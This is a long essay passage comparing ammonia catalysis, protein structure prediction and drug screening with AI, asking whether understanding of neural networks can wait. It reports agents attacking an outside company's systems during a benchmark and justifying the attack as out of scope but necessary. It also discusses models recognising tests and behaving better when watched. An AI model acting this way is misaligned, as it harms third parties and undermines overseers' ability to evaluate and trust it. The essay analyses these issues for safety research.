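By the early 1900s chemists were using thermodynamics to plan factories. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen combine to form two of ammonia, the raw material for fertilizer. High pressure favours ammonia because four molecules become two. Low temperature also favours ammonia because the reaction gives off heat, but the reaction is then very slow. Fritz Haber measured the equilibrium and found that at 500 °C the gas would contain only about 0.1% ammonia at ordinary pressure, but about 18% at 200 times that pressure.

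Haber needed a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without changing the final balance, but no one knew how to calculate which substances would do this for nitrogen. His best one was osmium, which was too rare for a large industry to rely on. At BASF, Alwin Mittasch and his team therefore tried every substance they could think of in small reactors designed for quick changes. By 1912 they had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances.

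Reasoning from earlier results guided the search. In late 1909 a sample of Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well as a catalyst, although other kinds of iron had failed. Mittasch suspected that impurities in the ore were helping, so he began adding small amounts of other substances to pure iron. This led to a catalyst made of iron with a little aluminium oxide and potassium, and BASF opened its first ammonia factory in 1913. Most ammonia plants still use a very similar catalyst.

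Chemists took decades to explain how an iron catalyst helps turn nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia. In the 1930s Paul Emmett and Stephen Brunauer found that iron took up nitrogen at about the rate at which ammonia formed, which suggested that nitrogen uptake was the slow step. They could not tell whether the nitrogen molecule split before it reacted with hydrogen. Gerhard Ertl settled the question in the 1970s and early 1980s with clean iron crystals in an extreme vacuum. When he raised the amount of hydrogen, the number of single nitrogen atoms on the surface fell, so the hydrogen must have been reacting with them. The nitrogen molecule splits first, and hydrogen atoms then join each nitrogen atom one at a time. Potassium makes the splitting easier. Ertl won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this and other work on surfaces.

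Mittasch's search does not seem to have delayed the explanation. Surface science already existed, and it grew over these years without losing support. Some of the best early work came from industry, including Irving Langmuir's at General Electric. Emmett worked at a laboratory that the US government had set up after the First World War to secure its own supply of nitrogen compounds, so the success of BASF's process helped to pay for research into how it worked. Ertl's experiments could not have come much earlier, because they needed vacuum pumps and electron detectors that laboratories could not buy until about the 1960s.

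The explanation let chemists make predictions about untested catalysts. They could calculate how strongly each metal should bind nitrogen, see why iron, ruthenium and osmium work so well, and choose new mixtures to try. Mittasch's notebooks recorded which substances had worked but gave little guidance about metals he had never tested. Even so, the explanation did not transform the industry, because the old catalyst was already good.

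### The dispute over mass-producing protein structures

Some biologists complained that brute-force projects were taking their funding. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the Protein Structure Initiative, which paid large centres to determine protein shapes in bulk. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. The centres planned to determine the shape of at least one protein in each major family by experiment and estimate the rest with software.

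Most structural biologists instead chose a protein because they had a question about what it did. By 2007 some prominent ones, including Gregory Petsko and Peter Moore, were publicly calling for an end to the initiative. They thought the centres were producing shapes that few biologists needed, while ordinary grants were getting harder to win. Its defenders replied that the centres had made each structure much cheaper to determine and had found many shapes unlike any seen before. The programme closed in 2015.

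This case is closer to crowding out than steam or ammonia, because the rival research existed and both sides competed for money from the same agency. But the initiative took only a few percent of the budget of the institute that ran it, so cancelling it would not have saved many other grants. The critics also objected more to the choice of proteins than to any loss of theory. Traditional laboratories usually explained what a protein does when they determined its structure, but they rarely explained how the chain had folded.

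Neither side seems to have planned for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that learned to predict protein structures from a public archive, which held about 170,000 of them in 2020. The centres had contributed several thousand, chosen for their variety, and traditional laboratories had contributed most of the others. AlphaFold also relied on enormous collections of gene sequences. If two positions in a protein tend to change together as it evolves, they probably touch in the folded shape, and a program can find such pairs by comparing thousands of related sequences. That method rests on an idea about why proteins evolve as they do, so AlphaFold did not succeed by brute force alone.

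### A predicted shape is not an account of folding

AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and estimates how accurate the prediction is. It does not show the steps by which the chain folds. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three shapes, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible arrangements, and trying them all at ten trillion a second would take over 10²⁷ years. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so folding can't be a random search through every arrangement.

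Biophysicists had a reasonable answer to this puzzle long before AlphaFold. In most of the arrangements a protein can reach, small movements toward the final shape lower its energy, so the chain tends to move toward that shape. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated twelve small proteins folding and unfolding, using a computer built for such simulations. The simulations help explain folding, but they were too slow for most proteins, and biologists who only needed a protein's shape had little use for them.

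AlphaFold might have made protein folding a less attractive subject by solving the part that most people cared about, even though it did not displace a theory that was about to solve the prediction problem. Testing this would require counting grants and papers on folding pathways before and after 2020, with separate figures for researchers who had moved into prediction.

Laboratories still add more than 10,000 experimentally determined structures a year to the public archive, and many use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret their data. The predictions make each experiment easier, but they also give researchers less reason to do one when they trust the prediction.

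Lu and colleagues looked for wider effects in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025, counting nouns as they had for computer science. New ideas rose and fell twice. The larger wave accompanied cryo-electron microscopy, in which biologists freeze molecules and image them with electrons. The second, much weaker wave began in late 2018, when the first version of AlphaFold won a prediction contest. But the number of ideas in active use grew strongly during this wave. Lu and colleagues think AlphaFold revived old research by solving structures that experimenters had been unable to solve.

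If that is right, AlphaFold gave other scientists more to explain, even though it explains nothing about folding. But it probably did not cause the whole rise, because the 2018 version was much less accurate than its successor, and most biologists could not use AlphaFold until DeepMind released the later version in 2021. The larger wave was in cryo-electron microscopy, a way of looking at molecules that came out of academic laboratories. New ideas in that field began to decline even before *Nature Methods* named it method of the year in late 2015. A burst of ideas followed by a decline may therefore be typical of any powerful new tool.

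### Scientists who use AI tools

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and three colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers to see how AI affects the range of subjects that scientists study. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026), scientists doing AI-assisted work published about three times as many papers as others and got almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.6%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, as AI-assisted work moved toward the subjects with the most data.

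The first pair of numbers probably overstates the benefit to any one person, because energetic and well-funded scientists may be the first to adopt new tools. The shrinkage in topics is small by comparison, but it fits the protein case. The public archive holds a vast number of finished shapes and nothing similar exists for folding pathways, so a scientist who wants to use AI has an obvious reason to work on the shapes.

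The two studies also share an author, James Evans, so they are not fully independent evidence of narrowing. Neither measures understanding, but Castellacci and colleagues discuss a more direct danger to it, which Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett described in 2024 as "illusions of understanding". A scientist normally notices a gap in her knowledge when she gets stuck. If an AI tool gets her past the difficulty, she may never discover the gap.

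### Why more screening produced fewer drugs

Scientists in other fields were drawn to convenient data before AI researchers were. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a hundredfold fall overall. In 2012, the economist Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's Law, after Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards, because the tools of drug research had been improving almost as fast as computer chips. By the end of the 1990s, chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules a year as at the start of the 1980s.

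They suggested four causes. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of good, cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, and companies got used to solving problems by spending more. The fourth was a "basic research–brute force" bias, too much faith that molecular biology and mass screening would raise the odds of a drug working in people. The trend has since stopped. Scannell's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* describes a modest improvement after 2010, which he attributes partly to companies turning to rare diseases with simple genetic causes. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, he called the years since 2010 roughly flat.

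The bias combines theory with brute force, which people arguing about AI usually treat as opposites. From the 1980s, drug companies increasingly began with a theory that a particular protein drives a disease, then screened huge collections of molecules for any that stuck to that protein. Earlier researchers had tested far fewer compounds on living tissue or whole animals, and sometimes on patients under conditions that would horrify us now. Scannell recalls that the developers of beta blockers used pieces of beating guinea pig heart. Such tests were slow, but they showed many effects of a drug at once, including ones nobody had a theory about.

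Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model of why this might matter. Let $y$ be a candidate's score on a laboratory test, and $r$ how well it would do in patients, both in standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between them is $\rho$, then

$$r = \rho\,y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random and stands for everything the test misses. Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients, which means $r$ has to be at least 2.33, and suppose the correlation is 0.5. A company that keeps only the best candidate in 10,000 is choosing scores of 3.72 or more. A candidate right at that cut-off has an expected result of half that, 1.86, which is not good enough. Screening ten times as many raises the cut-off only to 4.26 and the expected result to 2.13. Improving the correlation to 0.6 and screening no more than before gives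 2.23, and also leaves less to chance.

Scannell and Bosley write in their summary that a gain of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in screening efficiency. The body of the paper supports a weaker claim, of tenfold or more over much of the range they studied. The table applies their formula to three cases, each starting with a company that keeps the best one in 10,000 candidates, and shows the share of chosen candidates that would work.

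| Candidates that would work | Correlation at the start | Success rate at the start | Correlation up by 0.1 | Ten times the screening | A hundred times the screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 12% | 21% | 15% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 35% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 4% | 7% | 14% | 31% |

With a poor test, the small improvement helps more than a hundredfold increase in screening. With a middling test, it helps more than a tenfold increase but less than a hundredfold one. In the last row, more screening helps far more than the small improvement, because the test is already good and successes are extremely rare. Scannell and Bosley say this too, so their claim is best read as a warning against scaling up a bad test. Combining several mediocre tests doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, where one candidate in ten is good, a single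 test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each success, while three tests with correlations of 0.6 need 70.

Scannell and Bosley's arithmetic is sound, but their historical explanation is harder to check. They suspect that the tests in use have become less predictive over time, partly because a good test leads to good drugs. Once those drugs are cheap, companies move to other diseases, such as Alzheimer's, for which the tests are poor. Scannell and Bosley call this a hypothesis because nobody can measure how well most of the tests predict results in patients without giving patients a large number of unselected compounds.

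A test can also predict results without explaining them. Researchers can rank drugs correctly by testing them on a piece of guinea pig heart without learning how the drugs work. Scannell points out that regulators still approve drugs whose mechanism is unknown, and that the accepted explanation of how lithium works has changed during his career while the drug has remained effective.

### Drugs found without a target

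Between 1999 and 2008, US regulators approved 50 small-molecule drugs that worked by a new mechanism. Researchers found 28 of them by the older method of watching for a useful effect in cells or animals, and only 17 by starting from a target, although most of the industry's effort went into targets. Among drugs that followed an existing one, 83 came from targets and 30 from observed effects. A company may need luck to discover a new mechanism, but knowing the mechanism greatly helps it design the next drug.

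The result changes when the count runs to 2013 and includes biological drugs such as antibodies. Of 113 drugs with a new mechanism, 78 came from work on a target. Most of the rest began with a compound whose effects were already known, and only eight came from mass screening without a target. Target-based drugs typically took 20 years from first idea to approval, so the earlier period ended too soon to include many of them. Nearly all the drugs found without a target dated from before 1985, when the newer methods hardly existed.

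There is also good evidence that knowing a cause helps drug development. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a drug mechanism with support from human genetics is 2.6 times as likely to succeed as one without. The advantage is larger when researchers are more confident that they have found the right gene. They may still not understand the disease in detail, and some of the difference may arise because diseases with genetic support are simpler. But a company that knows its target matters in people has learned something it could not learn by screening more compounds against the wrong target.

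Drug discovery therefore only partly meets the tests for a delay. A rival method, slower testing on tissue and animals, lost support to a promising theory combined with fast screening, well before that combination had proved itself. The older method could have kept finding drugs with the tools of its time, as it had for decades. If anything was delayed, it was probably medicines. Explanations of disease advanced quickly throughout, and the industry's mistake was to trust some of them too early.

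The reasons companies neglected better tests also have a parallel in AI. When a company develops a more faithful model of a disease and uses it to find a target, the first successful trial in patients reveals the target to competitors, who can then make their own drug without having paid for the model. Academics have little reason to do the work either, since checking whether a mouse resembles a patient is tedious and seldom leads to a famous paper. Investing in explanations of neural networks has the same drawback, and would have it even if scaling had never succeeded.

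### How far the comparisons hold for AI

The four cases differ from AI and from one another in how much experiments cost, how easily researchers can observe the mechanism, and how fast the thing they are explaining changes.

| Case | Cost of an experiment | Access to the mechanism | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | High at full size | Heat, pressure and work were measurable | Decades |
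| Ammonia | Low for each catalyst | Surface atoms out of reach until about the 1960s | Main catalyst much the same for a century |
| Protein folding | High in the laboratory, low for a prediction | Final shape visible, steps hard to observe | Proteins barely change |
| Drugs | Low in a screen, very high in patients | Partial, and hard to confirm in people | About 20 years from idea to approval |
| Large AI models | Low for small models, very high for the largest | Every internal number is open to whoever holds the model | Months |

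AI differs from ammonia synthesis most in how easily researchers can observe and test what they are studying. Mittasch had no way to see nitrogen atoms on iron, so more theorists in 1912 would have made little difference. Researchers can look inside neural networks, and Simon and colleagues note that few fast-moving sciences make experiments so easy to repeat. This makes the ammonia case less reassuring than it looks. If the instruments already exist, a shortage of people could be delaying an explanation. But researchers may lack the right concepts, as Carnot's contemporaries did, and hiring more of them would not reliably produce those concepts.

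On cost, AI looks more like drug discovery. Training hundreds of small models costs a tiny fraction of what one large training run does, so researchers can use them much as medicine uses mice. Small models are useful to the extent that what happens in them also happens in large ones. µP is a cautionary example, since its designers tested it carefully and its explanation still turned out to be wrong for most of a realistic training run. By Scannell and Bosley's reasoning, making small experiments modestly more representative of large models could help more than running ten times as many. Improving them this way would be a sensible use of some of the computing power that scaling has made available.

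Language models are replaced much faster than Mittasch's catalyst, and this difference is the hardest to overcome. Ertl's account was useful when he completed it because factories were still using the catalyst. Someone who took as long to explain a language model would be describing one that had gone out of use decades earlier. Carnot's theory avoided this problem because it covered every heat engine, including kinds not yet built.

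## Can understanding be left until later?

Farmers used fertilizer made with BASF's catalyst for decades before chemists could explain how the catalyst worked. If AI is similar, scaling could have slowed the study of neural networks without doing much harm. So the claim that the delay is harmful needs separate support, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. Testing may substitute for explanation, stronger AI may soon explain models for us, and models may be easier to explain once they stop changing so quickly.

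### Testing in place of explanation

In an essay on rigor, Nguyen of Google DeepMind describes how a field can manage without explanations. Nguyen separates three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor means being clear about terms such as "intelligence". Epistemic rigor means establishing knowledge through proofs, careful experiments and successful predictions. Operational rigor means making systems work reliably by testing them, monitoring them and correcting their failures. Aircraft engineers use tests to confirm that a plane behaves as predicted by a theory they already trust. AI developers mostly have no such theory, so for them operational rigor "substitutes for" prior understanding.

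Doctors also often use drugs before anyone can explain how they work, and few people would want them to withhold a good drug until somebody could. Insisting on explanation can also mean accepting weaker performance. Nguyen points out that people could trace every step of the older symbolic AI programs, which performed poorly outside carefully restricted settings.

But a test covers only the cases that somebody tries. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate $p$ and passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once

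$$p > \frac{3}{n}$$

roughly. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03%. In a million conversations a day, that would be 300 failures. For a chatbot that recommends films this is fine. Ruling out a failure that happens once in a billion uses would take about three billion tests, which is a problem if one such failure could be a disaster.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Nguyen cites a study of image classifiers that were much better at recognizing cows on grass than cows on a beach. A tester who used only photographs from farms would have missed this, however many they used. Someone who knew that the classifiers relied on the grass could have predicted the failure without any beach photographs. A tester who thought of beaches would have found it too, so an explanation is most useful when nobody has thought of the right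 test.

Medicine also has a safeguard that AI developers partly lack. Nguyen observes that practical and ethical constraints stop medical researchers from repeatedly adjusting a treatment to improve its score. AI developers can easily adjust a model this way, and they often train it to do well on the same measures they use to judge it. A high score may then reflect the training more than how the model will behave elsewhere.

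Unlike a drug, a model may recognize when it is being tested, and models are getting better at this. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it does not recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of its rate outside tests. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error, but it would make testers more confident in the result.

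A model's ability to recognize tests does no harm if it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But this is hard to check from the outside, because every attempt to observe the model's behaviour is another test. Looking inside the model can help. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, they saw more bad behaviour.

Testing itself can also be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, describe how OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark in July 2026 attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This was a serious failure, but it is weak evidence that the world needed interpretability sooner, because the agent stated its reason in plain English and stronger security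 around the test might have been enough to stop the attack.

Mathematical guarantees would avoid some of these problems, because a proof can cover every input in a defined range. Nguyen reports that these methods are hard to apply to large modern models and mostly work where people can say precisely what counts as correct. A rule like "never deceive the user" is harder to state precisely than "never output a number above 100."

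### Leaving the explaining to stronger AI

In 2026 AI systems began to settle research questions that people had been unable to answer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. If AI can do this, it seems reasonable to hope that it will explain neural networks too. Theorists who struggle with that problem today may then be wasting their effort, since a later model could solve it.

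AI has already helped to prove a basic result about neural networks. In *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose neurons apply the function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, one of the most widely used designs. They asked whether a deep network can compute anything that a shallow one can't, no matter how many neurons the shallow one has.

The question comes down to finding the largest of several numbers. For two numbers, one layer of neurons is enough, because

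$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

A network can find the largest of eight numbers by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, with four comparisons in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. For $n$ numbers, this takes $\log_2 n$ layers, rounded up. Mathematicians already knew that any function a ReLU network computes is a sum of such maxima, some with a minus sign, and adding them up needs no extra hidden layer. So if a network could always find the maximum in a few layers, all the other functions that ReLU networks compute could be computed in a few layers too.

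Hertrich and three others had conjectured that no network could use fewer layers than the tournament. In 2025 another team, which included Hertrich and Brunck, disproved this by showing how to find the largest of five numbers in two layers instead of three. A computer-assisted search later found a way to do it for twelve numbers. Brunck and colleagues have since proved that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs, and therefore for every function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute. An earlier result shows that one hidden layer isn't enough.

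Two groups of authors first worked on separate proofs, and both used AI heavily. In one proof, people devised the overall strategy, and ChatGPT supplied a key construction and the proof of an important lemma. In the other, people outlined the approach, and Claude worked out small cases, found patterns and proposed constructions for the general case. Claude then translated the second proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

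This is a real advance in learning theory, but it doesn't explain why deep networks work so well. It rules out one answer, that depth lets them compute functions which shallow networks can't. The remaining candidates are that deep networks need fewer neurons or are easier to train. The proof itself gives some idea of how much the number of neurons can matter. For ten numbers, a tournament needs nine comparisons in four layers. The main sum in the second proof runs over every choice of one number, every ordering of the other nine and every subset of eight positions, for a total of

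$$10! \times 2^{8} \approx 929 \text{ million}$$

terms, before any leftover ones. More economical formulas may exist, but nobody would build a network this way.

A second result concerns training by gradient descent, which can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the error, even if the error is lower elsewhere. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) shows that a problem that has no such traps with unlimited data can have them when the error is calculated from a finite sample. One author had worked out part of the theory in 2021 and suspected that the traps existed, but could not prove it. In August 2026 ChatGPT tested the idea numerically and then suggested where to look for the traps. The researchers passed its rough argument to a system in which one copy of the model wrote proofs and another checked them. The result applies to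 a class of optimization problems, not to neural networks in particular.

Researchers are also building AI systems specifically for machine learning theory, such as *VALG* (2026) and *pAI/MSc* (2026). These systems and the agents that already describe neurons make it likely that AI will do much of the explaining.

These results don't mean that people should have waited, because in both cases AI finished something that people had set up. The question about depth already had years of partial results, and the conjecture about traps had been in an unpublished manuscript for five years. If those researchers had decided in 2021 to leave theory to future machines, the machines would have had less to work with. Waiting makes more sense for laborious tasks, such as describing millions of neurons one by one.

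People also have to be able to check what AI produces. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five new results in an abstract branch of mathematics. AI systems supplied the key ideas and proofs, but the paper still stresses that experts need to verify them. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can do much of this work for theorems, though Brunck and colleagues still had to make sure that the formal statements meant what they were supposed to. No such program can check the claim that a group of neurons makes a model lie, so researchers have to test it by experiment.

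Having one model check another helps less if both make the same mistakes. If a model's explanations are wrong 10% of the time and an independent checker misses a tenth of the errors, 1% of all the explanations will be wrong and still pass. If the checker is a copy of the first model and misses 80% of the errors, 8% will. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much evidence that they relied heavily on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents", according to VandeHei and Allen. An unreliable assistant is merely annoying in most research, but it is a worse problem when the question is whether models of the same kind can be trusted.

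A correct explanation may also be of little use if nobody can follow it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites studies that found AI proofs wordy, focused on local details and more reliant on procedure and algebra than on structural insight. It also compares AI proofs with those in Euclid's *Elements*, and finds that AI was more likely to depart from the human proof when the proof was complex. These differences may be harmless if people only need to know that a theorem is true, but people need to understand an explanation of a model to decide what to do about the model.

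Nguyen raises the possibility that a large network has no short explanation that people could understand. Even then, an AI might learn to predict the network's failures from its internal activity, and people could check the predictions without following the AI's reasoning. That would be very valuable for engineering and safety, but scientists, like the Babylonian astronomers, would have good forecasts without knowing why they come true.

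### Waiting for the technology to settle

Explaining something takes less work if it stays the same, as BASF's catalyst did. Nguyen calls AI a moving target because the field keeps creating the things it is trying to explain, and each generation of models brings new abilities and new ways of failing. Researchers who waited until designs had settled could study one kind of model thoroughly and avoid repeating the work.

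Whether this is a good bargain depends on the cost of going without an explanation in the meantime. Suppose an explanation costs $K$ now and $K/m$ in $T$ years, and that lacking it costs $h$ a year. Ignoring interest, waiting pays if

$$K\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) > hT$$

If an explanation costs $10 million today and will cost a tenth as much in three years, waiting saves $9 million. Waiting is worthwhile only if going without the explanation costs less than $3 million a year.

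In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that waiting could do enormous harm. He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thinks nobody can stop AI progress but people can influence the order in which things happen, and he wants interpretability to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful. On this view, it doesn't matter that models would take less work to explain after the technology has settled, because the most dangerous period may come before then.

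He gave dates, which makes his argument unusually easy to check.

| Amodei's expectation in April 2025 | Date | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | As soon as 2026 or 2027 | AI has solved long-standing research problems |
| Interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems | By 2027 (a goal) | Anthropic uses it in audits, which are getting harder |
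| A dependable "MRI for AI" | Within 5 to 10 years, so 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |

Capabilities are advancing near the early end of his range. VandeHei and Allen report that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence. Brockman has an interest in saying so, but the mathematical results do not depend on anyone's opinion. If the geniuses arrive in 2026 or 2027 and the MRI between 2030 and 2035, people will live with very powerful models for three to nine years before they can examine them properly.

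The goal for 2027 was meant to cover some of that gap. In 2025 Amodei could cite an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some with interpretability tools. By November 2026 such tools were used in audits of new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator equipped with them examined transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

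That is progress, since an auditor who read only the model's words could have missed much of this. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The tools can detect a problem here without establishing how serious it is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. It is hard to say how close the company is to detecting "most model problems", because nobody has a complete list to compare against, but on this evidence it looks unlikely to meet that goal in early 2027.

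Amodei has interests in this argument. His company sells the models that make the race urgent, and he hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage. He also uses the race to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors. He argues that a lead of one or two years would let democracies use some of that time for interpretability. That would help only if they slowed down, and a company with a lead may prefer to keep it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen its security, which is some evidence that companies can slow down when they have a specific reason to.

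### Who pays for the delay

Testing can't give scientists the explanation they want, but they can usually wait for one. A good theory of deep learning would be about as interesting in 2040 as in 2030, and deep learning may well be easier to study by then. Waiting does more harm in sciences that use AI. Amodei notes that models have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns behind the predictions often give biologists no insight. Interpretability has begun to help with this, so postponing it also delays some biology.

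Engineers have the strongest case for waiting, because their failures are mostly frequent and visible, and they can fix a failure and try again. The exceptions are businesses where a few mistakes would be very expensive or the law requires reasons for decisions. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where a lender may be legally unable to use a model whose decisions it can't explain. But an AI company that loses customers for this reason can win them back by investing in ways to explain its models' decisions, so some of the cost of delay falls on those who can fix the problem.

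Safety is different, as Nguyen also concludes. Alignment, unlike capability, is partly about what a system must never do. The worst failures may be too rare to show up in tests, and deception could hide them. Amodei compares testing for deception with asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is unreliable. Trial and error also works poorly if the first error is a catastrophe.

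Suppose that, in the example, an explanation would remove a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident. Going without it then costs $100 million a year on average, far more than the $3 million at which waiting stops being worthwhile. But if spending $10 million now has only a 1% chance of producing the explanation, the expected benefit falls to $1 million a year, which is below that threshold, and waiting looks sensible again. All these numbers are invented, but two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to hurry if one thinks today's research has a fair chance of working and the other thinks it has almost none.

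The historical record doesn't settle whether understanding can wait. Amodei wrote in 2025 that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and that he could sympathize with people who found the theoretical arguments unconvincing. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that agents can knowingly exceed their instructions and harm outsiders, but not that an explanation of the model would have prevented the attack. The argument that delaying understanding is harmful is strongest for safety, but it rests mainly on accidents that have not happened yet.
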